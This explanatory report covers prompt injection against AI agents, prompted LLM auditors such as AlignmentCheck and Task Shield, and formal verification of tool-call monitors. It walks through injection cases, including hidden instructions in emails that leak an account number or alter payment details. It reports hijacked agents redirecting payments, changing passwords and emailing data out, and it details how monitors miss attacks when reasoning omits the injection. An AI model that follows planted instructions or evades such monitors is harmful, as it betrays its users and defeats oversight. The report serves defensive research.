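# Can prompt injection subvert LLM monitors that audit an agent's reasoning, and what would formal verification add?

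## What are an agent's monitor, a prompt injection and a formal proof of security?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as email, a web browser or a shell. Much of what it reads is untrusted text, such as emails, web pages and files that someone other than its user or developer may have written. This text can contain instructions, and the model may follow them. Prompt injection means planting instructions in a model's input.

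Some developers respond by running a second language model that reads the agent's reasoning and planned actions and judges whether they still serve the user's request. They rely on test results to decide how far to trust this model. Others put ordinary code between the agent and its tools to block certain actions, and prove mathematically that it blocks them in every case, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

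### The agent loop

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, define an agentic system as one that receives a broad goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, calls tools, observes the results and revises its plan until it finishes or meets a stopping condition. People check on it much less often than it acts.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times before the user gets an answer. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous one,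 so a web page that the agent opened at step three is still part of the input at step thirty, unless the conversation has grown so long that the harness has condensed it.

A trace is the record of an agent's run. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) represents it as an ordered list of events, each with an actor and one of four types: thinking (the model's written reasoning), message, tool call, or observation (what a tool returned). A monitor is any component that inspects an agent's reasoning or actions and can flag or block them. In the paper's design, the monitor runs just before an action that would change another system, leave a lasting change or deliver a result. It receives the initial context, the trace so far and the pending action with all its arguments, and returns PASS or BLOCK.

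Liu and colleagues withhold the thinking events from their monitor because agent software records them inconsistently. Other monitors depend on these events. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, reads the agent's reasoning. It is a prompted auditor, which is a general language model given instructions and a few worked examples but not trained for auditing.

### Instructions and data in one stream

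Unlike an ordinary program, an agent has no separate channels for commands and inputs. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer's prompt, the user's request and the results of tool calls all sit in a single context, divided only by textual separators. Codex labels each item in its prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant), but according to Bolin, a role indicates how much weight the content should have. Weight is a matter of degree, so an attacker's text can still change what the agent does.

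In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and a poorly written program executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by marking the field as data, so the database engine can never reinterpret it as a command. A language model has no such marking inside it, because it only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. Training and formatting can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the wrong place, but David C argues that they try to add a distinction the underlying technology lacks, and that the flaw may never be completely fixed. He recommends using safeguards that are not themselves language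 models to limit what the system can do.

An injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in content that the agent reads, so the attacker doesn't need access to the agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example small enough to reason about completely. Alice asks her assistant to summarise an email. The assistant looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task doesn't require. The email is from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch an address on the attacker's site that includes the account number. If the model follows the instruction, the request itself sends the number to the attacker.

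The theft requires a secret the agent can access, text from an outsider, and a way to send the secret out. Removing any one of these stops the attack, but the assistant may no longer be useful.

Injections of this kind have appeared in real emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign whose messages contained a conventional lure for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Another of its examples is an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false "priority action" to the summary, changing a supplier's payment details. The attacker doesn't need the assistant to call a tool, because a misleading summary may be enough to make an employee wire the money.

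### Four places for a defence

In Alice's case, a defender could act on the email before the model reads it, on the model, on the model's reasoning and proposed action, or on the tool call.

Defences on the incoming text either filter out whatever a classifier labels as an injection or mark the text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. A filter has to detect the attack from the email alone, before anyone knows what the agent will do with it. Defences in the model mostly work through training. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of StruQ, which puts instructions and data into separate channels and fine-tunes the model to follow instructions only from the instruction channel.

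During the run, a monitor can compare "fetch this address" with "summarise this email" and notice that they do not fit. Liu and colleagues argue for monitoring at this point because input screening happens before the consequence is apparent, and a verdict on the finished run may come after the harm. They also point out that legitimate actions often depend on outside text (a hotel booking depends on the hotel's web page), so a monitor cannot simply block every action that untrusted text has influenced. It has to judge whether the influence was proper. A prompted auditor does this by reading the trace, and if the trace includes the email, the planted instruction is in the auditor's input too.

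Runtime enforcement replaces judgement at the tool call with ordinary code that checks each action against a policy, a precise statement of which actions or data flows are allowed. The code need not recognise an injection. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDojo* that it does need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do, which users often do not provide. A request such as "deal with whatever this email asks for" leaves the action open, and in their tests attacks succeeded much more often on requests of this type.

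Wang and colleagues sorted 41 defence papers, collected up to October 2025, by where the defence intervenes. Eighteen work on text, seven on the model and sixteen at execution. Only two of the sixteen check whether an action fits the user's task; the rest control data flows, enforce rules or isolate parts of the system. Judgement and code are not fully separate, since some of these systems use a language model to write the rules or to decide which data to trust.

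### AgentDojo and the measures

Much of the evidence on these defences comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that simulates an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It contains 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 injection tasks, such as sending a security code to the attacker. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same application gives 629 security cases. In each case, the agent encounters the attacker's instruction in a tool's output while working on the user's task. The benchmark has since grown to 949 pairs in version 1.2.1, according to *SecOPD* (2026). Of these, 560 are in the office workspace, so an overall average now mostly reflects office tasks.

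After the run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated world to determine whether the user's task or the attacker's was carried out, for example whether the appointment exists or the money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model for this check because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the model evaluating it. A language model prompted to audit an agent might be hijacked in the same way.

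The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, but definitions of success vary. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a strict rate, which requires the harmful call with the right arguments, and a relaxed rate, which also counts botched attempts. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent still completes with a defence in place, measured with or without an attack. When measuring utility under attack, Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as completed only if the run has no adversarial side effects, whereas *SecOPD* can count the same run as a success for both the user and the attacker. Figures for utility under attack from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

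Monitors are also measured by their detection rate, or recall, which is the share of attacks they flag, and their false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases they flag. Neither means much alone, since a monitor that blocks everything detects every attack. An auditor that Liu and colleagues built on Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and 6 to 8% of the others. At a 6% false positive rate, an agent taking ten harmless actions would be wrongly blocked at least once in about 46% of runs if the errors were independent (1 − 0.94¹⁰). In the original AgentDojo tests, false positives made many ordinary tasks fail, because one detector aborted the run whenever it flagged a tool's output.

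An attack success rate of zero needs checking against utility for the same reason. In AgentDojo trials of Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, *Render Before Reading* recorded no successful attacks, but the traces showed that the agent often put off underspecified financial actions instead of carrying them out, which gives an attacker less to hijack.

### What a formal proof establishes

Formal verification means producing a machine-checked proof that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the model covers. We can illustrate this with a very small program that sits between Alice's assistant and its tools and keeps a list of the tools the assistant currently holds.

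```
held = {inbox, fetch}

before untrusted text enters the prompt:
    remove fetch from held

when the agent requests a tool:
    allow the call if the tool is in held
    otherwise deny it
```

The property to prove is that once untrusted text has entered the prompt, the program allows no fetch.

A proof also needs a mathematical model of the system. Here the model's state consists of the list *held* and a yes-or-no flag, *tainted*, which starts at "no" and turns to "yes" when untrusted text arrives. The only events are the arrival of untrusted text and a request for a tool, which can occur in any order and any number. The mathematical model includes the language model only as a source of requests and lets it request anything at any time, so the proof also covers a language model that follows every planted instruction.

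The proof shows, by induction on the number of events, that whenever *tainted* is "yes", *fetch* is not in *held*. At the start *tainted* is "no", so the claim holds. When untrusted text arrives, the program removes *fetch*, so the claim holds afterwards. A request for a tool changes neither the flag nor the list, so the claim still holds. It therefore holds after any sequence of events, and since the program allows a fetch only when *fetch* is in *held*, the property follows. Professionals write each step for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows by the rules of logic. Dongol uses one called Isabelle/HOL to define a monitor of nearly this form and prove a stronger result about it, which compares the agent with one that never obeys untrusted text.

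The proof also rests on assumptions that connect the mathematics to a running assistant. Dongol lists seven for his theorems, and three of them matter even for this toy example: the assistant can reach its tools only through the program, the email does not enter the prompt until *fetch* is off the list, and a denied request has no effect that the attacker can observe. The trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Here it includes the small program and the harness that calls it, but not the language model.

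The theorem covers only its stated property. Enforcing that property would not have stopped the false payment instruction in Barracuda's invoice example, where the damage is in the summary and nothing is sent out through a web request. The theorem also doesn't show that the assistant is useful, since a program that denied every request would satisfy the property too. Dongol therefore treats task completion as a separate check.

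### "No attack succeeded" and "no attack can succeed"

Suppose an agent completes all 629 of the original AgentDojo cases without a successful attack. If the trials were independent, the true attack success rate would be below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. That bound holds only if future attacks resemble the tested ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to use different ones.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack against the particular defence under test. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard stopped every attack on a fixed list, but 28% succeeded when the attacker could adapt them, even though the attacker could observe only whether each attempt had worked. Four other defences also kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero on that agent. Adaptation raised the rate against all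 of them except Progent, which enforces rules on tool calls.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw a larger jump when its staff fitted new attacks to an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and tested them on others. The success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. In a separate test of five injection tasks, making 25 attempts at each instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Those models are old now, but in a later public contest, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and found at least one successful attack against every model, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

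Dongol observes that benchmarks cannot show that no attack succeeds. A benchmark tests a finite list of attacks, whereas the theorem about the toy program covers every sequence of events that its model allows, including requests prompted by emails that nobody has written yet. No wording of an email can produce a counterexample, because the proof does not depend on the wording.

The deployed system may not match the model used in the proof. According to Dongol, a harness that checks and executes every call, as AgentDojo's does, meets the requirement that all tool use pass through the monitor. An assistant with a browser outside the monitor's control does not meet it. Alice's account number could leak through that browser even though the theorem holds for the model.

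## How does a prompted auditor check an agent's reasoning, and how well does it score?

AlignmentCheck is one of three guardrails in LlamaFirewall, an open-source toolkit that Meta released in April 2025. The other two are PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that screens incoming text for injections, and CodeShield, which searches the code an agent writes for insecure patterns. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck as "still experimental", although Meta was already using the toolkit in production.

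### From trace to verdict

AlignmentCheck sends the instructions and worked examples, together with the agent's trace, to a general language model (the judge) instead of using a model of its own. This technique, called few-shot prompting, doesn't change the model, so a developer can revise the auditor by editing text.

The judge receives the user's objective and the trace, including the agent's written reasoning. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation, the judge compares the agent's behaviour with the objective and looks for contradictions or drift from the task. It reads the whole trace because some injected steps seem harmless in isolation. For example, looking up an account number is ordinary when the user wants to pay a bill but suspicious when they want an email summarised.

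Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* illustrates this with a travel-planning agent. A user asks for a five-day beach trip for under $2,000. The agent opens a review site with a hidden instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send the summary to an outside address. PromptGuard 2 scans the page first and drops it if it detects an injection. If it misses the injection, the agent may start gathering names, dates and preferences from the earlier conversation. AlignmentCheck is supposed to flag the run at this point, before any data has left the system, because summarising the chat history is not part of planning a trip.

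The judge's verdict has three fields. The observation describes what the agent did, the thought compares this with the objective, and the conclusion is "true" if the agent seems compromised. Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial* prints the verdicts on two sample traces. In one, the agent books an appointment and emails a confirmation, as the user asked, then tries to attach a malicious file to the email. The judge accepts the earlier steps but flags the attachment as unrelated to the task and outputs "true". In the other, the agent fetches the user's latest message before it retrieves details of a code repository. The judge classifies fetching the message as a reasonable preparatory step and outputs "false".

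LlamaFirewall converts "true" into a score of 1 and the decision "human in the loop required", and "false" into a score of 0 and the decision "allow". It returns this decision to the program that runs the agent. If a human is required, that program has to hold back the pending tool call and show the reason to a person, because the judge cannot block the call itself. In the travel example, a flag halts the agent before it sends the request to the attacker's address.

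Each check adds a delay. Meta's software calls the judge through a hosted service, and in the tutorial's log about two seconds pass between the first printed verdict and the service's reply on the second trace. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a similar check that runs before each tool call and again on the tool's output. Its median delay is 1.5 seconds with the default judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and about four to six seconds with the GPT-5 models. At 1.5 seconds each, 20 checks add half a minute to a run.

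A monitor can avoid this delay by working in parallel with the agent, but it may then respond too late to prevent an action. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews a model's reasoning and actions asynchronously and can stop some conversations. OpenAI warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the conversation does not undo it.

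### Scores on attacks

Meta tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo with ten language models as the agent. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without the toolkit and 1.7% of the time with it, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the paper from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The judge was Llama 4 Maverick, also made by Meta.

The 1.7% is the joint result for PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck, according to a second summary of the paper by Chennabasappa and colleagues. The AI vendor OwnYourAI reports that AlignmentCheck alone reduced the attack success rate by 84%, which would leave it just under 3%. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a rate of 7.5% for PromptGuard 2 alone. If AlignmentCheck had stopped 84% of the attacks that got past PromptGuard 2, the joint rate would have been 1.2% instead of 1.7%, so AlignmentCheck was probably a little weaker on those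 attacks.

Attack success varies widely between agents, which an average over ten agents does not show. When Ma and colleagues ran a fixed set of attacks on undefended agents in three of AgentDojo's applications, 58.6% succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, 6.9% against GPT-5.4-mini and 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. An auditor that stopped 84% of otherwise successful attacks would prevent about 490 per 1,000 attempts on GPT-4o-mini but two or three per 1,000 on Claude Haiku 4.5. The number of false alarms would not fall in the same way, because they come from harmless runs.

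Meta measured false alarms on its own dataset, where AlignmentCheck detected 83% of the attacks and flagged 2.5% of the harmless cases. Both rates depended on which model acted as the judge. OwnYourAI's summary lists a detection rate of 90.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is better than Maverick's, but with 4.6% false positives. It describes the loss of utility as minimal with Maverick, moderate with the 70B model and severe with the 8B, 3B and 1B Llama models, which all raised many more false alarms. A developer therefore can't make the auditor much cheaper just by giving the same prompt to a small model.

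Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) independently tested AlignmentCheck in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, without the rest of LlamaFirewall and with GPT-4o as the underlying model. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck lowered the average success rate of four fixed types of attack from 15.6% to 1.7%, broadly in line with Meta's result. On the 2,040 cases in Agent Security Bench, it lowered the rate only from 31.0% to 13.8%.

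Ji and colleagues explain that the attacker's tools in Agent Security Bench imitate functions a user could plausibly want, and that defences based on recognising intent tend to mistake them for legitimate tools. AlignmentCheck, a defence of this kind, can more easily detect an injected action that is clearly unrelated to the task, such as sending a security code to a stranger, than one that resembles a normal step. AgentDojo contains many clearly unrelated injections, so its scores may overstate the auditor's ability.

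### How many flags are real?

*Cybersecurity for Agents* does not specify whether the 2.5% false positive rate is per check or per run, and either is possible with Meta's software. Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall* shows a function that scans a complete conversation and returns one verdict. If Meta applied it to stored traces, the rate is per run. In live use, however, AlignmentCheck monitors the agent as it works, and a run of 20 steps may need 20 verdicts.

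Suppose 2.5% is the false-positive rate per check and the errors are independent. A harmless run then has a 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, chance of getting through 20 checks without a flag, so the auditor flags about 40% of harmless runs. But the errors are probably not independent, because successive checks reread mostly the same trace, and a judge that accepted an unusual but legitimate step once will often accept it again. If the errors do tend to occur together, the auditor flags between 2.5% and 40% of harmless runs.

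Even the lower end of this range produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Take 100,000 runs, of which one in 1,000 contains an attack, and let the auditor give a single verdict on each:

| | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacked | 100 | 83 | 17 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | about 2,500 | about 97,400 |

The auditor raises roughly 2,580 flags, of which 83, or about 3%, are real. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take a person 86 hours, and the auditor would still have missed 17 attacks. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.08%, or one in 1,200 harmless runs, for half the flags to be real at the same detection rate.

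With 20 independent checks per run, the auditor flags nearly 40,000 harmless runs, so even if it catches all 100 attacks, only about one flagged run in 400 is an attack.

This problem doesn't show up in a test set with as many attacks as harmless cases. OpenAI tested its check on 1,000 synthetic traces, half of them containing a misaligned action. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and the threshold set so that 1% of harmless traces raise a flag, the check found 98.6% of the misaligned ones. That makes 99% of the flags in the test set correct, but only 9% of flags would be correct if one trace in 1,000 were misaligned. The misaligned actions were also easy to spot. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a meeting with a colleague and the agent also looks up the user's bank accounts.

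The base rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, since an agent that reads a public inbox may meet far more attacks and one that works on a company's internal files may meet far fewer. The false positive rate will also vary with the agent's work. Ji and colleagues found rates of around 10% for most of the defences that inspect an agent's run, and attribute most of those defences' loss of utility to false alarms. At 10% per run, with the other numbers unchanged, fewer than 1% of flags would point to real attacks.

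### Smaller questions and second chances

AlignmentCheck makes one judgement on the whole trace and sends flagged runs to a person. Other prompted auditors answer narrower questions and return the flag to the agent, which can then correct itself.

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, start by having a language model extract a list of tasks from the user's request. The model then extracts every instruction it can find in the agent's messages and the tools' outputs, and scores how much each one contributes to each task. For an instruction *e* and a user task *t*, the score *s(e, t)* runs from 0, for no contribution, to 1, for a direct contribution. Ordinary code adds up the scores:

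*S(e) = Σₜ s(e, t)*

Task Shield treats an instruction as misaligned only if this sum is 0. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a day's appointments, the agent's call to the calendar might score 0.9. If the calendar entry contains an instruction to email a stranger, that instruction scores 0. Task Shield then tells the agent to ignore that instruction and reminds it of the user's tasks. It also blocks any of the agent's tool calls that fail the same test, but lets the agent try again.

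On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and judge, Jia and colleagues' Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. Utility under attack rose from 50.1% to 69.8%, because the agent more often ignored the injection and finished the user's task. These figures come from one trial per case. Ji and colleagues report that Task Shield has a very high false positive rate but almost no loss of utility, which they attribute to the agent being able to retry after a false alarm instead of abandoning the task.

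Task Shield's extra model calls slow the agent down. In Slack tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the median conversation took 6 seconds without a defence and 63 seconds with Task Shield, and a quarter of the defended conversations took more than three minutes. A version that checked only the tools' outputs took 19 seconds but let 4.8% of attacks succeed, compared with 1% for the full system.

Task Shield stopped most attacks even with a weak judge. When GPT-3.5-turbo judged a GPT-4o agent on the Slack tasks, attack success fell from 92.4% to 4.8%, although utility without an attack also fell, from 81% to 71%. Scoring one instruction against one task may be easier for a weak model than judging a long trace. However, Jia and colleagues did not test small Llama models, so their result doesn't directly contradict Meta's.

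*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies three checks in a fixed order. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first checks whether the developer's instructions permit the tool, then whether the purpose of the call fits the user's request, and finally whether the arguments match the people and details the user specified. If the user wants to email Alice and the agent addresses the message to someone else, the call passes the first two checks but fails the third. The judge works from a cleaned history without the raw web pages or emails.

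With all three checks in place, the strongest indirect attack on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo succeeded 0.7% of the time, down from 45.1% without a defence. Removing only the check on purpose raised the success rate of indirect injections to 13.3%, and removing only the check on arguments raised it to 8.9%. The check on tools mattered mainly for direct injections, in which the user is the attacker.

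When a call fails a check, AgentVisor sends the agent the rule it broke and the actions still allowed, and the agent proposes a replacement. In ablation tests, the agent completed 66.7% of the user's tasks under indirect attack with this correction step and 13.3% when AgentVisor only blocked the call. Harmless tasks took 9.1 seconds on average instead of 6.5.

However, the program executes the replacement call without auditing it. When Ying and colleagues tried further rounds of correction, attack success stayed at 1.7% and utility rose by less than two percentage points, while a second round increased the delay by 45%. The unaudited replacement calls did little damage in their tests, but nothing in the design prevents an agent from proposing another harmful call after the warning.

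### What examples in a prompt can change

Developers can adjust a prompted auditor mainly by changing its criteria for what to flag. OpenAI's check flags tool calls unrelated to the user's goal, harmful operations the user didn't request, and private data unrelated to the request. It doesn't flag incomplete answers or actions that are reasonable but inefficient. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the check should flag a bank transfer but not a clumsy weather search. Such rules are easy to write in English but would be hard to write in code for every possible task.

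A prompt can also change how the judge handles borderline cases. Jia and colleagues first required an answer of "aligned" or "not aligned", but the results were unstable, and the judge sometimes rejected legitimate preparation, such as checking which meeting rooms are free before booking one. They switched to graded scores, so that an indirect but useful step can receive a value between 0 and 1, and kept the rule that only a total of 0 counts as misaligned. This made the auditor more lenient, since any instruction with even a slight connection to the task now passes.

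The examples in a prompt can also contradict its written rules. Task Shield's prompt instructs the judge to give 0 to a clearly unnecessary instruction, but its sample answer gives 0.5, a passing score, to an instruction described as "unnecessary or unrelated to achieving the primary task". Jia and colleagues did not test how much this inconsistency matters. Writing the check in code would not automatically resolve the inconsistency, but the code would apply the same one of the two rules every time, and a developer could read it to find out which.

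A model may fail to apply even clear criteria. In OpenAI's test at a 1% false positive rate, GPT-4.1-mini detected 98.6% of misaligned traces, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano detected none. GPT-4.1-nano found most of them at looser thresholds, so it had some ability to tell the cases apart. But it also labeled some harmless traces as misaligned with high confidence, so raising the threshold could not separate the two groups.

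An auditor can also fail because the surrounding software cannot read its answer. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) used injection tasks from AgentDojo to test a defence that relies on a model's safety verdicts. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, attack success fell to 2.5%. With Grok-4 it fell only from 76.8% to 47.3%, because the software often could not parse the verdicts. On the paper's own tasks, attack success against Grok-4 with the same defence was 0.9%. A prompt that reliably produces readable verdicts on one set of tasks can therefore fail to do so on another.

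Ordinary code can fix part of this by rejecting any answer that is not in the required format and holding the action until it receives a valid one. An unreadable verdict then causes a delay or a false alarm instead of a missed attack. But this code cannot check whether the judgement is right, so a well-formed "false" from AlignmentCheck allows the action even if the agent is sending out the user's private data.

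Like the agent, the judge has no separate channel for instructions, and its prompt can't create one. Task Shield uses a prompt to warn the judge that information from tools may not be trustworthy and to rank it below the user's request, but nothing enforces that ranking. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may extract or score instructions wrongly if it is weak or if an attacker deliberately probes it, which makes the auditor itself a possible target of injection.

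## Does an agent's written reasoning show that it has been hijacked?

Even an auditor that nobody attacks can catch only what the trace shows. AlignmentCheck missed 17% of the attacks in Meta's own test, and such misses can have different causes. The agent's reasoning may not mention the injected instruction, or it may contain a harmless justification for a harmful action. In both cases the reasoning lacks evidence of the attack, so a stronger auditor would not find it there. But a stronger auditor could catch attacks that a weaker one misses even though the agent writes that it is about to follow the instruction.

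### When does the agent commit?

An agent built on a reasoning model often writes hundreds of words between reading an email and acting on it. If the agent had already decided what to do while reading the email, this text would only be commentary on the decision. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*. They replayed recorded AgentDojo runs exactly up to the moment when the injection first appeared in the agent's input, then let the agent continue eight times with reasoning switched off and four times with it on. The reruns start from identical inputs, so any difference in their outcomes must arise after the agent has read the injection.

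For each starting situation *s*, let *p(s)* be the probability that the agent follows the injection, and let *ȳ* be the average over all situations. The share of the outcome that was fixed at reading time is

*V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))*

*V* is 1 if every situation either always or never leads to a hijack, and 0 if all situations carry the same risk. For example, if half the situations led to a hijack 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, *V* would be 0.92. With 90% and 10%, it would be 0.64.

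The main agent, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, started from 518 situations. With reasoning, *V* fell from 0.91 to 0.62, and the share of situations in which the reruns disagreed rose from 7% to 28%. So the situation still determined most of the outcome, but more than a third now depended on what happened after the agent read the injection.

Jia, Liu and colleagues then cut the reasoning off at 30%, 50% and 70% of its length and sampled four continuations from each cut. In the banking situations where outcomes varied, the text up to those points determined 36%, 55% and 62% of the outcome variance that remained at reading time. Continuations matched the original outcome in 73% of cases from the 30% point and 84% from the 70% point. The decision therefore forms gradually, and the reasoning contributes to it.

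This pattern doesn't hold for every model. For Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B on banking tasks, *V* was only 0.53 without reasoning and fell to 0.30 with it. For SmolLM3-3B, it was 0.25 with or without reasoning. Reasoning didn't reliably make agents safer either. It lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 42% to 32% but raised Nemotron's from 6% to 51% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 62% to 80%. All of these models are small or no longer new. The more robust DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the injection in one of 120 reruns, and one case is too few to show when the outcome is determined.

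### Reading the decision as it forms

If the decision forms during the reasoning, a monitor that reads along could raise an alarm before the agent acts. Jia, Liu and colleagues asked several models to read the unfinished reasoning and estimate how likely the agent was to carry out the injected instruction. They told these monitors the instruction, which a deployed auditor would not know.

To score a monitor, they paired a hijacked run with a safe run from the same situation and counted how often the monitor rated the hijacked one as riskier. Guessing scores 0.5. They also used the continuations to estimate the best score that any reader of the same text could reach. The results for Qwen3-8B on banking tasks were:

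| Monitor | 30% of reasoning | 50% | 70% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best possible (estimate) | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, judging simulated actions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

At the 30% point GPT-4o was guessing, but many of its later misses came from misreading the text. At the halfway point, there were 33 runs in which the text already determined that the agent would comply. GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash without reasoning both gave low risk scores to nine of them, although the agent discussed the injection in seven of those nine. In one, the agent took the instruction for a note from the user and wavered over whether to update a scheduled payment. Both monitors gave this text the lowest possible risk score, but the agent then redirected the payment to the attacker's account,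 as it did in all four continuations.

Stronger monitors more often missed runs in which the reasoning did not mention the injection. At the 30% point, two of them missed 15 runs on banking and Slack tasks that were already headed for a hijack, and in nine of these the reasoning had not mentioned the injection. In another run, the agent looked for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. Its reasoning up to the halfway point never mentioned a password or the injected text, and every monitor that read the reasoning put the risk near zero. The agent then followed the injected instruction and changed the account password, both in that run and in all four continuations.

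The monitor in the table's last row caught this case by letting the agent continue four times from the same point and having GPT-5 judge the resulting tool calls, so it didn't need the reasoning to be informative. GPT-5 was not told what the injection was. Each check requires four continuations and four verdicts, and looking more than one turn ahead also requires a sandboxed copy of the agent's environment.

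### Exposure, recognition and response

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, looked at what an agent writes immediately after it has read an injection. They had GPT-5.4 classify 634 such turns by Qwen3-8B, using only the reasoning and the tool call from that turn:

| What GPT-5.4 found | Turns | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
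| No deliberation about the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Risk recognised, but no successful response | 298 | 47.0% |
| Successful defence | 140 | 22.1% |

The reasoning was empty in 26 of the turns without deliberation. In other such turns, the agent may have named the injected task as though the user had requested it, which an auditor could catch by comparing the plan with the request. Where the agent recognised the risk but did not respond, an auditor could act on the warning in its reasoning.

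When GPT-5.4 found a successful defence, the attack eventually failed 92.9% of the time. But it found one in only 47.8% of the turns from runs where the attack failed, so the absence of an explicit defence doesn't mean the agent has been hijacked. The turns came from especially difficult banking and travel settings, and the percentages may be quite different for a model that attackers rarely hijack.

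All 634 turns had already triggered a linear probe, a detector that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal states, the numbers the model computes as it processes its input. The weights are learned from labelled examples, and the probe produces a score before the model writes its first word of reasoning. Dong and colleagues tested such probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, using attacks, tasks and developer instructions absent from the training data. Given one turn that followed an injection and one that did not, the probes scored the injected turn higher 93.4% to 97.9% of the time. Under two adaptive attacks, the figure was at least 95.6% for the two models tested.

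The injection can therefore be detected from the model's internal states even in turns where its reasoning does not address the risk, but detecting it does not show whether the model will obey it. Probes that Dong and colleagues trained to predict whether the attack would succeed did worse, at 82.5% to 89.1%. A probe on Qwen3-8B also worked about as well on text from other models, which suggests that it mostly detects a property of the input. Jia, Liu and colleagues found that probes could not predict compliance any earlier than a simple word-frequency classifier could.

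An alarm for exposure is still useful if responding to it barely disrupts the agent's normal work. Dong and colleagues used the probe to decide when to insert a short warning at the start of the agent's reasoning. Attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3.5-27B completed 89.7% of harmless tasks, down from 92.4%, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better than before. The effect of adding these few sentences is further evidence that the reasoning influences the action.

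But correct reasoning does not guarantee a safe action. In some of the remaining failures, the agent wrote the right safety judgement but made a tool call that violated it. In one case, the agent compared restaurants in Paris in its reasoning, picked one and planned to give the user the details. It then emailed its notes to an address the user had never mentioned. An auditor that read only the reasoning would have seen an ordinary restaurant search.

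### How often does reasoning leave out what mattered?

Researchers usually measure omissions with multiple-choice questions. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

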